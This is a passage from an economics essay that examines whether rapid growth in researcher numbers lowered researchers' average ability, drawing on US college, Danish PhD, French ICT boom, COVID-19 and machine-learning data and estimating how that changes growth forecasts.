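People who are still patenting after several years are also a select group. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that more able authors have longer publishing careers. If the same is true of inventors, each comparison sets the survivors of one decade against all the entrants of the next, which again makes the newcomers look weaker. The study also found that the quality of a scientist's research declines steadily over a career, which would have the opposite effect. It is unclear whether the errors cancel out, so the patent figures are consistent with a decline in ability but are a weak guide to its size.

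A Danish expansion of doctoral places, in which researchers could measure students' IQ, provides a more direct test of dilution.

### Could something else have widened pay?

The estimate of a fall by half therefore depends mainly on pay, which is an imperfect measure of research ability because it also reflects employers' profits, location and bargaining. Many scientists also accept less money for work they enjoy. The earnings data in the appendix leave out anyone who worked 48 hours a week or more, which probably excludes many of the most driven researchers. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) avoids salaries by inferring how productive researchers believe they are from what they would pay for research inputs. It finds that productivity is very skewed and that identifying talented scientists better could bring large gains. These findings suggest that talent is hard to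 identify and that salaries probably miss much of it.

Ekerdt and Wu rely on the change in the spread of pay since 1960, so their estimate is not necessarily biased if pay reflects ability imperfectly. But a change in how pay relates to ability would bias it. For example, if employers now reward small differences in ability more than they used to, pay would have become more unequal even if the mix of abilities among people who went to college had stayed the same.

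In the draft, Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that they attribute the entire increase in the spread to selection. They considered subtracting the increase among workers without degrees to account for causes that affect everyone, but decided against it. Pay differences in that group seem to have mostly separate causes, so the subtraction could make the estimated fall much too small. They add that other causes could have narrowed the spread among graduates, in which case selection would account for more than the observed increase.

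As a rough calculation, suppose general ability is lognormal and graduates went from the top 10.5% of the labour force in 1960 to the top 37% in 2017. The spread in pay increases by about 0.22, the same as in the draft's model.

| Share of the wider spread due to selection | Fall in graduates' average ability |
|---|---|
| All | 55% |
| Half | 45% |
| A quarter | 36% |

Even if three-quarters of the increase had nothing to do with selection, average ability would have fallen by more than a third. The fall remains this large because the variance depends on the square of the differences in ability, so halving the variance reduces the differences by only about 30%. The calculation leaves out the choice between research and other graduate work, which has little effect in Ekerdt and Wu's estimates. It also assumes, as they do, that researchers are a random sample of graduates in general ability.

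Ekerdt and Wu also assume that research ability is lognormally distributed. They are comfortable with this partly because data on job changes can help to show how ability is distributed among people close to the choice between research and other graduate work. But most of the dilution comes from the choice to go to college, and people don't move in and out of having a degree. The job-change data are therefore least helpful for the college choice, where the results depend most on the lognormal assumption.

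If ability followed a Pareto distribution, the spread of pay would contain no information about selection. The proportional differences among people above a cutoff are the same wherever the cutoff is, so letting in more people doesn't change the variance of log pay. College expansion on the American scale would have cut graduates' average ability by 47% with a tail index of 2, or by 34% with a tail index of 3. Dilution would then have been substantial, but it wouldn't explain why pay became more unequal.

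The draft's model also fits the level of inequality less well than the change in inequality. In 1960, the variance of log earnings was 0.20 among researchers and 0.40 among other graduates. In the model, it is about 0.35 for both groups. Ekerdt and Wu suggest that the data understate inequality because surveys miss or cap the highest incomes. That could explain why the variance for researchers is lower in the data than in the model, but it would widen the gap for other graduates, whose variance is already higher in the data.

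Other economists have measured selection into college with different methods and found similar results. Pedro Carneiro and Sokbae Lee estimated that the extra pay of college graduates would have been about 30% higher if graduates' average ability had not fallen between 1960 and 2000, compared with 32% in Ekerdt and Wu's model. James Heckman, John Eric Humphries and Gregory Veramendi put the gap in cognitive ability between graduates and people who finished only high school at about two standard deviations. The comparable gap between graduates and non-graduates in the model is 1.93 in 1960.

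These results support the claim that graduates' average ability fell as college expanded. They are about graduates in general, so they cannot confirm that researchers' ability fell by as much.

### Revising φ and long-run growth

If effective research input grew more slowly than headcount, ideas have not become harder to find as quickly as the headcount suggests. With no loss to duplication (λ = 1), φ follows from two growth rates:

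1. The idea production function is dA/dt = A^φ × Z. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, A^(φ−1) × Z.
2. If this growth rate is steady, A^(1−φ) must grow as fast as Z. That means (1 − φ) × g_A = g_Z, where g_A and g_Z are the growth rates of knowledge and effective research input.
3. Rearranged, φ = 1 − g_Z/g_A.
4. In the long run, effective input can grow only as fast as the population. The long-run growth rate of knowledge is therefore population growth divided by (1 − φ).

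Ekerdt and Wu use TFP as their measure of knowledge. The formula gives a φ of −0.8 when applied directly to the US data for 1960 to 2017, with headcount as the research input. For their main illustration, they round TFP growth to 1.5% a year and use headcount growth of about 2.6%, which gives a φ of −0.72. A 48.9% fall in average ability over 57 years is about 1.2% a year, so effective input grew by only about 1.4% a year, which gives a corrected φ of 0.07.

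The correction changes φ from negative to positive, which implies that existing knowledge helps new discoveries rather than hindering them, but at 0.07 it helps very little. In their January 2025 slides, Ekerdt and Wu describe the change as a move from "fishing out" a pond to standing on the shoulders of giants.

The change in predicted growth is more important. With population growth of 1% a year, predicted long-run growth rises from 0.58% to 1.08% a year, a factor of 1.85. If two economies started equally rich and grew at these rates, the faster-growing one would be twice as rich as the other after about 138 years. The table also applies the same formula to the newer estimate of the fall in ability and to the smaller falls from the rough calculation, with headcount growth unchanged.

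| Fall in average ability | Growth of effective input, per year | φ | Long-run growth, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | −0.72 | 0.58% |
| 36% by 2017 | 1.8% | −0.20 | 0.83% |
| 45% by 2017 | 1.5% | −0.01 | 0.99% |
| 48.9% by 2017 (2024 draft) | 1.4% | 0.07 | 1.08% |
| 52.6% by 2021 (2026 appendix) | 1.4% | 0.10 | 1.11% |

All these growth rates are below the past rate of 1.5% a year. Effective input used to grow faster than the population because the share of people doing research was rising, but that share cannot rise forever.

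The corrected growth prediction is 1/κ times the uncorrected one, where κ is the dilution factor. In the draft's illustration, κ is about 0.54, so predicted growth is about 1.85 times as high after the correction. This ratio depends on the growth rate of headcount but not on that of TFP, and the draft is inconsistent about headcount. The illustration uses 2.6% a year, but elsewhere Ekerdt and Wu say that the number of researchers rose sixfold between 1960 and 2017, which is 3.1% a year. At 3.1%, the correction raises φ from −1.1 to −0.3 and makes predicted growth 1.6 times as high.

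The sign of φ is therefore much less certain than the direction of the correction. Other methods also give very different values. According to Ekerdt and Wu, Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy imply a φ of −2.1. The economist Michael Peters estimated 0.88 from the settlement of people expelled to Germany after the Second World War.

Dilution also leaves much of the fall in research productivity unexplained. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. If researchers' average ability halved, dilution accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining fourfold fall must have other causes.

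The national average also can't be applied directly to a single field. The research workforce behind computer chips, for example, has grown much faster than research as a whole. Its quality may have been diluted more, or it may have attracted some of the most able people from other fields, which would not change the national average.

### Temporary and permanent diminishing returns

Ekerdt and Wu call dilution a transitional form of diminishing returns because it ends when the share of people doing research stops rising. They treat the losses from φ and λ as permanent.

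Suppose the most able 1% of a country's workers do research, and the workforce doubles with the same distribution of ability. If the most able 1% still do research, their average ability stays the same and effective input doubles. But with λ = 0.5, each such doubling raises the yearly flow of new ideas by only 41%, before any effect from φ.

If the number of researchers instead doubles because their share of a fixed workforce rises from 1% to 2%, dilution and duplication both reduce the gain. But that share can't double many times.

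When the share stops rising, average ability stops falling but doesn't recover. The decline affects growth only temporarily, but it permanently affects the level of research because the average researcher remains less able than before the expansion. If the share fell back to 1%, average ability would rise again, but total research input would fall.

A temporary effect can still last for decades. The share of Americans with degrees has been rising for more than sixty years. In the rough lognormal calculation, which assumes that selection explains all of the wider spread of pay, an increase from 37% to 60% of the labour force would lower graduates' average ability by another 31%. If researchers remained a random sample of graduates, their average ability would fall too, even if their own share of the labour force stayed the same.

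Allowing for duplication (λ below 1) doesn't change Ekerdt and Wu's correction to predicted growth. Their appendix gives long-run growth as λ times population growth, divided by (1 − φ). Past growth rates determine only the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which equals g_A/g_Z. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, the corrected φ rises from 0.07 to about 0.53, but predicted long-run growth stays the same. Dilution changes the prediction because it changes g_Z.

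Duplication and dilution should also affect pay differently. Duplication lowers the value of every researcher's work by a similar proportion, so it shouldn't make pay more unequal, whereas dilution usually does because it adds weaker researchers. Ekerdt and Wu use this difference to separate the two effects, and their method is only as reliable as their assumption that selection caused the wider spread of pay.

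## What happened to quality in other rapid expansions?

In 2002, the Danish government began requiring universities to take more doctoral students. The yearly intake had been steady at about 1,200, then grew by about 7% a year to about 2,400 in 2012. Most Danish men take a cognitive test for military service, usually at 18. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2024), in *Tapping into Talent*, linked the scores to records of who started a PhD and who applied for patents, so they could check whether the larger intakes were less able.

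As PhD cohorts grew, the average test scores of the men entering them fell slightly. Men who started a PhD in 2002 scored on average at the 83rd percentile, and over the next ten years this average fell by six percentile points, equivalent to a drop from about 114 to about 111 on a standard IQ scale. The larger cohorts produced more patents in total but fewer per person.

Duplication or inexperience could explain the lower number of patents per person, but not the lower scores on a test students took years before starting research.

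But many students have no score, partly because women and most foreign students never took the test. The records also begin only in 1995, so most of the men with recorded scores who started a PhD in 2002 were 25 or younger, while those who started in 2012 could be as old as 35. If people who start a PhD young tend to score higher, the average score would have fallen gradually even without the extra places. Akcigit and colleagues find a break in the trend, but their estimate of the trend before the expansion is too imprecise to rule out this explanation.

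It is also unclear how much research ability six percentile points represent. Akcigit and colleagues' model gives a rough answer. They assume that talent follows a Pareto distribution and infer a tail index of about 2.2 from the spread of pay among PhD graduates. Universities admit anyone above a cutoff who wants a PhD and can afford one. The calculation has three steps:

1. In the model, willingness and money do not depend on talent among people above the cutoff. An average at the 83rd percentile therefore puts the cutoff at the 66th, halfway between 66 and 100 being 83.
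2. An average at the 77th percentile puts the cutoff at the 54th. The share of the population above the cutoff rises from 34% to 46%.
3. With a tail index of 2.2, average talent falls by about 13%. The yearly intake doubles but its total talent rises only about 1.75 times, so the dilution factor κ is about 0.8.

This treats a test percentile as a percentile of research talent, but the two are different. Among men with the same level of education, those with higher scores were more likely to patent, so the test measures something relevant. But research also depends on qualities that the test misses.

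Denmark introduced research subsidies and grants for doctoral students in the same period, and in the model both attract abler people. If Denmark had only doubled its places, the average entrant would have been at about the 66th percentile by the same calculation, with 27% less talent than before and a κ of 0.55. The observed fall may therefore understate the effect of extra places alone. Akcigit and colleagues did not use the fall in scores to set up their model, but with the actual mix of policies the model also gave a decline of six points.

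### Sharper sorting into American colleges

A system can become more selective while it grows. Only a third of white American men born in 1910 finished high school, while nearly all of those born in 1960 did, and the median man in the later group spent some time in college. *Student Abilities During the Expansion of US Education* (Hendricks and Schoellman, 2013) collects more than two dozen studies of high school graduates' test scores, starting with people born around 1900.

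In the earliest studies, students who went on to college scored only about ten percentile points higher than those who stopped at high school. Researchers at the time were surprised that so many weak students continued and so many strong ones did not. The gap grew to nearly 30 points for people born in the 1940s and then levelled off. Hendricks and Schoellman attribute much of the change to testing. Universities began to test applicants, and high schools used test results to steer strong students towards college and weaker ones towards vocational courses.

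The average test score of college students can rise as enrollment grows if the gap between them and other young people widens enough. Suppose 20 of every 100 young people go to college and score ten percentile points higher on average than the other 80. The college students then average the 58th percentile. If half of all young people go and the gap is still ten points, that average falls to the 55th percentile. If half go and the gap has grown to 30 points, it rises to the 65th.

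Hendricks and Schoellman estimate the ability of American college graduates relative to high school graduates, expressed in wages. The ability gap widened by 14 percentage points between men born in 1910 and men born in 1960, almost as much as the pay gap. Expansion and sharper sorting each account for about half of the widening. Because the estimates are relative, they do not show whether expansion or sorting had the larger effect on college graduates' own ability.

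Expansion widened the gap, which can happen even when both groups become less able on average. When most people stop at high school, that group includes many able people. Once most able people go to college, the average ability of those who stop at high school falls, and it can fall faster than that of graduates. *Student Abilities During the Expansion of U.S. Education, 1950-2000*, an earlier version of the paper, estimates that lower average ability at a given level of schooling reduced wages by 31 to 58 percentage points.

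These studies used different tests and covered different places, and Hendricks and Schoellman acknowledge that test scores do not capture every ability. But they report similar trends when they compare only studies with similar methods, so a change in the kind of study probably does not explain why the gap nearly tripled.

The sharper sorting also matters for Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of the fall in US researchers' ability, because they assume that the most able people always go to college first. Most people working in 1960 were born between about 1895 and 1935, when college entry depended much less on test scores than it did later. The graduates working in 1960 were therefore probably less selected for ability than in the model, which would make the fall since then smaller than Ekerdt and Wu estimate.

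American colleges took half a century to change this much. Machine learning has grown far faster, and a field that doubles in a few years has less time to improve its selection methods.

### The dot-com boom

The information and communication technology (ICT) boom of the late 1990s was much quicker. In France, the share of new skilled workers who took their first job in ICT rose from 17% to 31%, then fell to 19% when the boom ended. Hombert and Matray (2019), in *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, followed these workers in payroll records until 2015. "Skilled" here means managers and professionals, so the group includes engineers but also many people who did no research.

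People who started in ICT between 1998 and 2001 earned 5% more at first than similar people who started in other sectors. The advantage disappeared after the crash, and by 2015 they earned 6% less. Over fifteen years, they earned about 4% less in total, or €18,000.

Low pay later in a career could mean that the boom had drawn in weak workers, that ICT skills had gone out of date, or that the whole sector paid badly after the crash. Hombert and Matray separated these explanations by comparing people who started before, during and after the boom.

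| Started work | Pay at the start, compared with other sectors | Pay in the long run, compared with other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | Similar or slightly higher | 6% lower |
| 1998–2001 | 5% higher | 6% lower |
| 2003–2005 | Slightly lower | About the same |

The people who started in 1994–1996 chose ICT before anyone expected a boom, so the boom could not have affected who entered in those years. They still ended up as far behind as the people who joined during the boom. If weak newcomers were the explanation, only those who joined during the boom should have fallen behind. The last group caught up, which suggests that the sector was not simply paying everyone less.

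Hombert and Matray also looked at the whole range of pay growth. They reasoned that an influx of weak workers should mostly lower the bottom of the range, but they found slower growth at the top as well. This test is less convincing than the cohort comparison, because a boom might attract people who are slightly weaker at every level.

Other results fit the idea that skills went out of date. Among people who joined ICT during the boom, long-run pay growth was slow for those in science, engineering and other technical occupations, but not for managers and business staff. The loss was larger in firms and industries with a higher share of technical staff. Job losses in the crash explain little of the relative decline in pay, because nearly all of it happened while people stayed in the same job. These workers were also no less likely to be promoted.

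Hombert and Matray (2026), in *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation*, again conclude that obsolete skills explain the losses better than selection or the crash do. They add that investors had disproportionately funded the firms whose workers later lost the most productivity.

This is a case of rapid growth without clear dilution, although average pay is a poor measure of the rare people who do the most important work. The skills of people who were already in the sector also went out of date, so output per person can fall after a boom for a reason that a count of entrants would miss. In a research field where skills go out of date in the same way, the standard set by experienced researchers changes over time, and newcomers who have learned the latest methods may compare well with them even if the newcomers have less underlying ability.

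### The rush into COVID-19 research

COVID-19 research needed a workforce within months. Kellogg Insight's *How Has COVID-19 Shaped Scientists and the Future of Science* (2021) reports that researchers produced 89,000 papers on the disease in 2020. Their authors included medical scientists, economists, engineers and education researchers. Because a doctorate takes years, almost all of them had trained for something else.

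Ryan Hill and colleagues studied what happens when scientists move into new areas, using more than 25 million papers published over 45 years. The further a paper was from its author's previous work, the fewer citations it received. They call this the pivot penalty, and they found it in nearly every part of science.

According to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the results, COVID-19 papers generally had a high impact because so many people wanted information, but the impact dropped steeply as authors moved further from their own field. Times Higher Education's *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* reports that COVID-19 papers tended to appear in better journals, but researchers who switched to the subject had a 61% lower "hit rate".

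Demand for a subject can hide a decline in the quality of work on it. Suppose a scientist's papers usually get 20 citations. She moves to a booming subject where every paper gets twice the citations it would get elsewhere, but her work there is only half as good. Her papers still get 20 citations, so comparing her record before and after the move shows no change. To see the decline, one has to compare her with people who were working on the same subject in the same year but whose earlier research was closer to it.

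The pivot penalty is an imperfect measure of ability. Newcomers may get fewer citations than well-known specialists for equally good work. People who move far from their field may also be those whose previous research was going badly. Citations also do not show whether a study's methods were sound, which was a serious concern when doctors were waiting for results.

Some of the penalty is probably due to inexperience. Most of the evidence from 2020 comes from people who had only months to learn a new subject. People who moved into machine learning from other sciences may have faced a similar penalty at first, but many of them have stayed long enough to learn the field.

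### Places, applicants and training

Fast growth alone did not determine whether quality fell in these cases. Average scores fell during the Danish expansion, but there were no clear signs of weaker entrants in the French ICT boom, which was faster. Cole and Meyer also found none in the hiring boom in American physics.

Expansions differ in whether they started with more places, which lowers the bar for entry, or with higher pay, which attracts more applicants. Akcigit and colleagues used their model to compare three ways of spending about 0.25% of Denmark's GDP. The average entrant starts at the 83rd percentile in each case.

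| Use of the money | Average entrant's IQ percentile afterwards | Increase in innovation |
|---|---|---|
| More doctoral places | 78th | 3.8% |
| Research subsidies | 84th | 6.4% |
| Subsidies for doctoral students | 87th | 9.6% |

The number of researchers rises only in the first row. In the other two, innovation increases without any growth in headcount, so a count of researchers would not show the improvement. Part of the gain from research subsidies comes from extra equipment, but the gain from student subsidies comes entirely from more able people entering research.

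These results depend on the assumption that many talented people want to do research but cannot afford the training. In the model, this group is about twice as large as the existing number of researchers. Danish children with richer fathers are indeed more likely to start a PhD, even among those with similar test scores. But money may not be the only reason, since families also differ in which careers they know about and encourage.

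The Danish data show that many able people were outside research. Even among men in the top 1% of test scores whose fathers were in the richest 5%, about 90% never started a PhD. Universities therefore admitted weaker students because too few of the strongest candidates applied, not because the country was running out of talent. A large rise in pay or prestige might have attracted more of them.

Unlike universities with a fixed number of places, employers in a technology boom can hire everyone whom higher pay attracts, so better pay increases the number of workers as well as the number of applicants. In the French case, ICT firms paid newcomers 5% more than other sectors did. This may have helped them grow without lowering their standards, or they may simply have had to pay more for people of ordinary ability. Hombert and Matray's comparison of cohorts is stronger evidence against a large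 decline in quality than for an improvement.

Danish doctoral programmes usually last three years and follow a two-year master's degree, so the extra entrants had time to learn their subject. Training could make them better researchers, but it could not undo the change in who entered. The scientists who moved into COVID-19 research were already proven researchers but had little time to learn a new field. If they had all stayed, the gap between them and the specialists would probably have narrowed.

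The number of PhD places in Denmark rose by 100%, but the rough calculation based on the fall in scores suggests that the number of willing candidates who could afford a PhD rose by only about 48% at each level of talent.

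## Who entered machine learning during the boom?

Denmark took ten years to double its yearly intake of doctoral students, while submissions to NeurIPS, one of the three main general conferences on machine learning, doubled about every three years. Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, a table of submissions by year, lists 1,397 for 2012, and NeurIPS (2025) reports 21,575 for 2025.

The other two main conferences are ICML and ICLR. ICML received 1,037 submissions in 2015, according to the encyclopedia entry *International Conference on Machine Learning*, and 24,661 for this year's meeting (ICML, 2026). ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions.

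Counting people is harder than counting papers because the same person appears on many papers. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) matched names across records to count how many different people had written computer science papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before formal publication. It also looked separately at eight AI categories, which include machine learning, computer vision, language processing and robotics. The first four growth rates in the table are derived from its figures.

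| Count | Period | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 | 46 times | 34% |
| First-listed authors of AI papers on arXiv | 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 | 38 times | 32% |
| Authors of ICLR submissions | 2017 to 2025 | 25 times | 50% |
| ICLR submissions | 2017 to 2025 | 24 times | 49% |
| ICML submissions | 2015 to 2026 | 24 times | 33% |
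| NeurIPS submissions | 2012 to 2025 | 15 times | 23% |

ICLR is much younger than the other two conferences, so some of its growth probably came from people who used to send their papers elsewhere.

Author and submission records don't cover new AI doctorates or the technical staff of AI companies, so they can't show how fast either has grown. The number of doctorates awarded also lags behind a boom. Suppose a doctorate takes five years and the number of people starting one begins to rise by 25% a year. The number finishing doesn't change for the first five years. It then rises by 25% a year too, but stays at about a third of the number starting. A count of doctorates also leaves out people who publish without ever earning one, and includes people who earn one and then leave research.

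### New people or new users of arXiv?

Some of the growth on arXiv comes from established researchers who started using the site. The number of computer science authors on arXiv grew by about 23% a year between 2010–2012 and 2021–2023, while the number in DBLP, an index of formally published computer science, grew by only about 7% a year. Li and colleagues also found that the share of DBLP authors with a preprint on arXiv rose by 25 percentage points between 2010 and 2023.

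If the whole gap between 23% and 7% came from wider use of arXiv, and AI researchers adopted it at the same pace as other computer scientists, the number of people writing AI papers would have grown by about 17% a year instead of 34%. Over thirteen years, that is roughly a sevenfold increase instead of a 46-fold one.

This correction is probably too large. AI papers make up 64% of the computer science papers in the arXiv sample, and probably a smaller share of those in DBLP. AI has grown faster than the rest of computer science, so the arXiv count would have grown faster than the DBLP count even if everyone had always used arXiv. But AI researchers may have started using arXiv faster than other computer scientists, which would make the correction too small.

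NeurIPS submissions are a useful check because they don't depend on who uses arXiv. They grew by 23% a year, and at ICLR the number of authors grew at almost exactly the same rate as submissions. Therefore, 20% to 25% a year seems a reasonable guess for growth in the number of people writing machine-learning papers, although one conference's share of the field can change.

Longer author lists add names too. According to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), the average number of authors on an accepted NeurIPS paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024. But each person appears on more papers than before, which limits the effect on the number of distinct authors. The number of first authors, which doesn't depend on the length of the list, grew almost as fast as the number of all authors.

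*Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts 194 AI authors in 2000 and nearly 54,000 in 2019, which is growth of about 34% a year. That rate is probably too high, because the dataset must have missed much of the field at the start. It includes only 91 papers from 2000, when NeurIPS alone accepted 152.

### The surge in submissions

NeurIPS submissions grew by about 13% a year between 2020 and 2024, then by 38% in 2025. ICML submissions rose from 9,653 in 2024 (Paper Copilot, *ICML 2024 Venue Overview*) to 12,107 in 2025 (Paper Copilot, *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*), then doubled in 2026.

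The number of trained researchers can't plausibly have doubled in a year. Submissions also grew unevenly across conferences. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports that submissions to CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, rose by only 24%, to 16,092.

Submissions can rise without any new researchers if each person writes more. Li and colleagues followed people who posted computer science papers on arXiv in both 2021 and 2025. They divided credit for each paper equally among its authors and found that the group's average output rose by 41%, from 0.70 to 0.99 papers a year. Some of this rise may reflect experience, since everyone in the group was four years further into their career. In 2025, about 2,500 authors, fewer than 1% of the total, each had credit for more than four papers and together accounted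 for 11% of all the papers.

Even so, most of the growth up to 2025 came from new authors. Li and colleagues attribute 99% of the growth in arXiv computer science papers between 2022 and 2025 to the number of authors, or 91% if only the first-listed author gets credit. Established authors wrote more, but average output per author stayed almost flat because newer authors write much less. These figures end before the 2026 doubling at ICML, so they can't show whether that also came from new authors.

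Language models have probably contributed to the recent surge. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, describe a growing concern about people who submit many papers with small variations on one theme, and say that generative AI has made the problem worse. The chairs of ICLR 2026 rejected papers that cited nonexistent works. Organisers of the 2026 NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, planned to request evidence of substantial human engagement for 12.7% of submissions.

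Language models can also add new names to the count of authors. According to ICLR's *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, much of the recent rise in submissions to machine-learning conferences comes from papers on which no author is qualified to review. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, and about 40% of those had authors who submitted several such papers. A count of researchers based on authorship would include both genuine newcomers, some with good work to show, and people who may have used a language model to produce something that looks like a paper in a field they barely know.

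For 2027, ICLR allows each author only one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors, and no more than 20 papers in total. These limits may reduce submissions, so a fall wouldn't show that the field had shrunk.

### First-time authors

About 309,000 people posted a computer science paper on arXiv in 2025, and about 131,000 of them (about 43%) posted their first that year. Two-thirds of all the 2025 authors had first posted in 2022 or later.

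Many of these people were not new to research. Of those who joined arXiv's computer science section between 2010 and 2024, about three-quarters had already published elsewhere, most often in computer science. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022), which covers the wider published literature, finds that 32% of the authors active in 2020 (183,559 of 570,833) had never published in computer science before.

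The least experienced group grew fastest. Between 2010 and 2024, the yearly number of arXiv entrants with no earlier publications of any kind rose about 21-fold, compared with about sevenfold for those with earlier computer science publications.

A high share of first-time authors doesn't prove that a field is booming, because nearly as many people may be leaving. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019), which covers research on language processing, finds that first-time authors made up around 48% of authors from the late 1980s until 2004.

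Turnover in computer science is also high. Of the roughly 156,000 people who posted computer science papers on arXiv in 2021, 56% posted none in 2025. Over the same period, about 240,000 people joined or returned, but the number of active authors rose by only 153,000. Some of those who stopped posting may still be doing research at companies that publish little.

Li and colleagues' figures imply that nearly two in five arXiv computer science authors in 2025 contributed to only one paper that year, as part of a team of at least five. Such a person might be a doctoral student who spent the whole year on the project or a physician who supplied some scans. A count of authors therefore includes many people who probably do something else for most of the year.

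Publication records also don't show whether an author is a school pupil, an undergraduate, a doctoral student or an engineer. They do show how long ago each author first published. From 2007 to 2015, half of the authors in language processing had been publishing in the field for no more than three years. By 2018, when the data end, half had been publishing for no more than two, which suggests that the field was becoming more junior.

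Most newcomers start out with an experienced co-author. Li and colleagues compared people who first published in computer science between 2010 and 2022. About 91% of them had at least one co-author on their first paper who had already published in the field. Of this group, 71% published in the field again within three years, compared with 52% of those whose co-authors were all newcomers. Working with an established author may help people stay, but established authors may also choose collaborators who are already more committed to research.

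### Disciplines, countries and employers

Among the 2024 arXiv entrants were about 26,000 people who had published before, but never in computer science.

| Previous field | Share of these entrants |
|---|---|
| Life sciences and medicine | 39.6% |
| Engineering | 35.3% |
| Physics and astronomy | 8.3% |
| Mathematics | 3.2% |

Physicists who move into machine learning are therefore much less common than biologists, doctors or engineers. Many of those from medicine and biology may be applying existing methods to their own subject rather than trying to improve them. Such work can be valuable, but it adds little to the research effort behind better AI models. Those who do change subject may suffer the pivot penalty. The table covers all of computer science because Li and colleagues don't give previous disciplines for AI alone.

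Mainland China now has the largest share of papers at ICLR. *AI研究格局巨變*, a report on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, describes an analysis by the researcher Dmytro Lopushanskyy of the institutions named on 5,356 accepted papers. Mainland China accounted for 43.7%, the United States for 31.9%, Hong Kong for 7.7% and Europe for 5.3%. It was the first time mainland China had been far ahead of the United States.

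Growth in new countries may limit dilution by enlarging the pool of potential researchers. The ICLR shares are only indirect evidence of this, because they describe accepted papers rather than people entering the field, and they show where authors work rather than where they grew up or studied.

Conference attendance is an even weaker guide to where researchers are. ICLR (2026) lists 2,375 participants from the United States and 1,804 from China, although China had more accepted papers. Attendance fell from 11,137 in Singapore in 2025 to 9,954 in Brazil in 2026. Travel costs, visas and the size of the venue all affect who attends.

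Companies remain large publishers. Among accepted papers at ICML 2024, Paper Copilot lists Google as an affiliation 580 times and Tsinghua University 363 times. At ICLR 2026, Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent together contributed 447 papers, about 8% of the total, while Tsinghua alone contributed 332. These figures don't show how many newcomers joined universities and how many joined companies, because they cover only a few institutions and only accepted papers. They also leave out any research that companies never submitted.

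### The frontier companies

The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, can recruit from the whole field, interview candidates and pay more than universities can. The average ability of their researchers may therefore rise even if the average across the wider field falls.

Suppose a field has 1,000 people of ability 3 and 9,000 of ability 1. The frontier companies employ 250 of each. The field then grows to 2,000 people of ability 3 and 38,000 of ability 1. Higher pay and better interviews help the companies expand to 1,200 people of ability 3 and 300 of ability 1.

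| Group | Headcount before | Average ability before | Headcount after | Average ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 10,000 | 1.2 | 40,000 | 1.1 |
| Frontier companies | 500 | 2.0 | 1,500 | 2.6 |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 1.16 | 38,500 | 1.04 |

The companies' headcount triples, but their effective research input rises 3.9-fold, so effective input per researcher rises by about 30%. A forecaster who applied the field's dilution to these companies would wrongly conclude that it falls.

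Companies can also grow too fast for this to work. If these companies had expanded to 6,000 people, their average would have fallen below 2 even if they had hired every person of ability 3 in the field. The result depends on how fast the companies grow compared with the number of very able people they can attract. Conference and publication records can't show which case is closer to the truth, because they don't include the companies' headcount, hiring or pay in 2025 and 2026.

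Even good company figures could overstate growth in research staff, because "technical staff" usually includes people who build products or run computer systems. The number of technical staff can triple while the research group stays the same size.

A company's hiring standard can fall even when it hires a smaller share of applicants. Suppose a company hires the best 100 of 10,000 applicants, and a few years later hires the best 250 of 50,000. Its hiring rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. But if the extra 40,000 applicants are all too weak to hire, the company has gone two and a half times as far down the same list of serious candidates, so its standard has fallen.

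Pay is also ambiguous evidence of ability, because two companies competing for the same person can double that person's pay without any change in ability. High offers are better evidence that average ability is rising if they attract able people who would otherwise have worked in another field, such as finance. If they only move people between frontier companies, the companies' combined research input doesn't change.

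### Which researchers should a forecaster count?

The most relevant group for a forecast about the leading models is the research staff of the companies that train them, excluding product engineers who don't also do research. The wider field matters too, because companies can use published methods, but it should be a separate input. Adding the two groups together would hide any change inside the companies, because there are many more outside authors.

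The number of first-listed authors is a better guide than the number of submissions for forecasting published machine-learning research. Counting only people who publish in more than one year would be better still, because it would leave out many who contribute once and move on. The number of new doctorates is mainly useful for estimating how many trained people will be available later.

The choice of researcher count can affect a forecast as much as dilution does. A field grows 4.3-fold in five years at 34% a year, but 2.2-fold at 17%. Using the lower rate has about the same effect as keeping the higher one and applying a dilution factor κ of 0.54, the value implied by Ekerdt and Wu's draft estimate for US researchers.

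## Are newer machine-learning researchers weaker on average?

A direct test would compare people who entered machine learning in different years at the same career stage, such as five years after their first paper. It would have to adjust for changes in the size of the field, the computing power available to each person, and publication habits such as the number of authors per paper. Otherwise, someone who started in 2020 could look weaker than someone who started in 2008 for reasons unrelated to ability.

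Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for people who joined after 2012, though several studies come close. *Individual and gender inequality in computer science* (2023) follows computer scientists by career age, but only those who started between 1970 and 2000. *Voices of Her* (2023) compares AI researchers' citations at the same career year, but its subject is the gap between men and women. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) follows people who published at NeurIPS and ICML in the decade before 2013, so it leaves out those who joined during the boom.

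*The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) compares researchers who entered natural language processing at different times, but it measures where they publish rather than the quality of their work. It also includes only people with at least three first-author papers, which would hide much of any dilution because it excludes everyone who wrote one weak paper and left.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes a yearly record of papers and citations for 223,703 authors of machine-learning papers between 1993 and 2021. These data may be enough for a first comparison of newer and earlier researchers, grouped by the year of their first paper.

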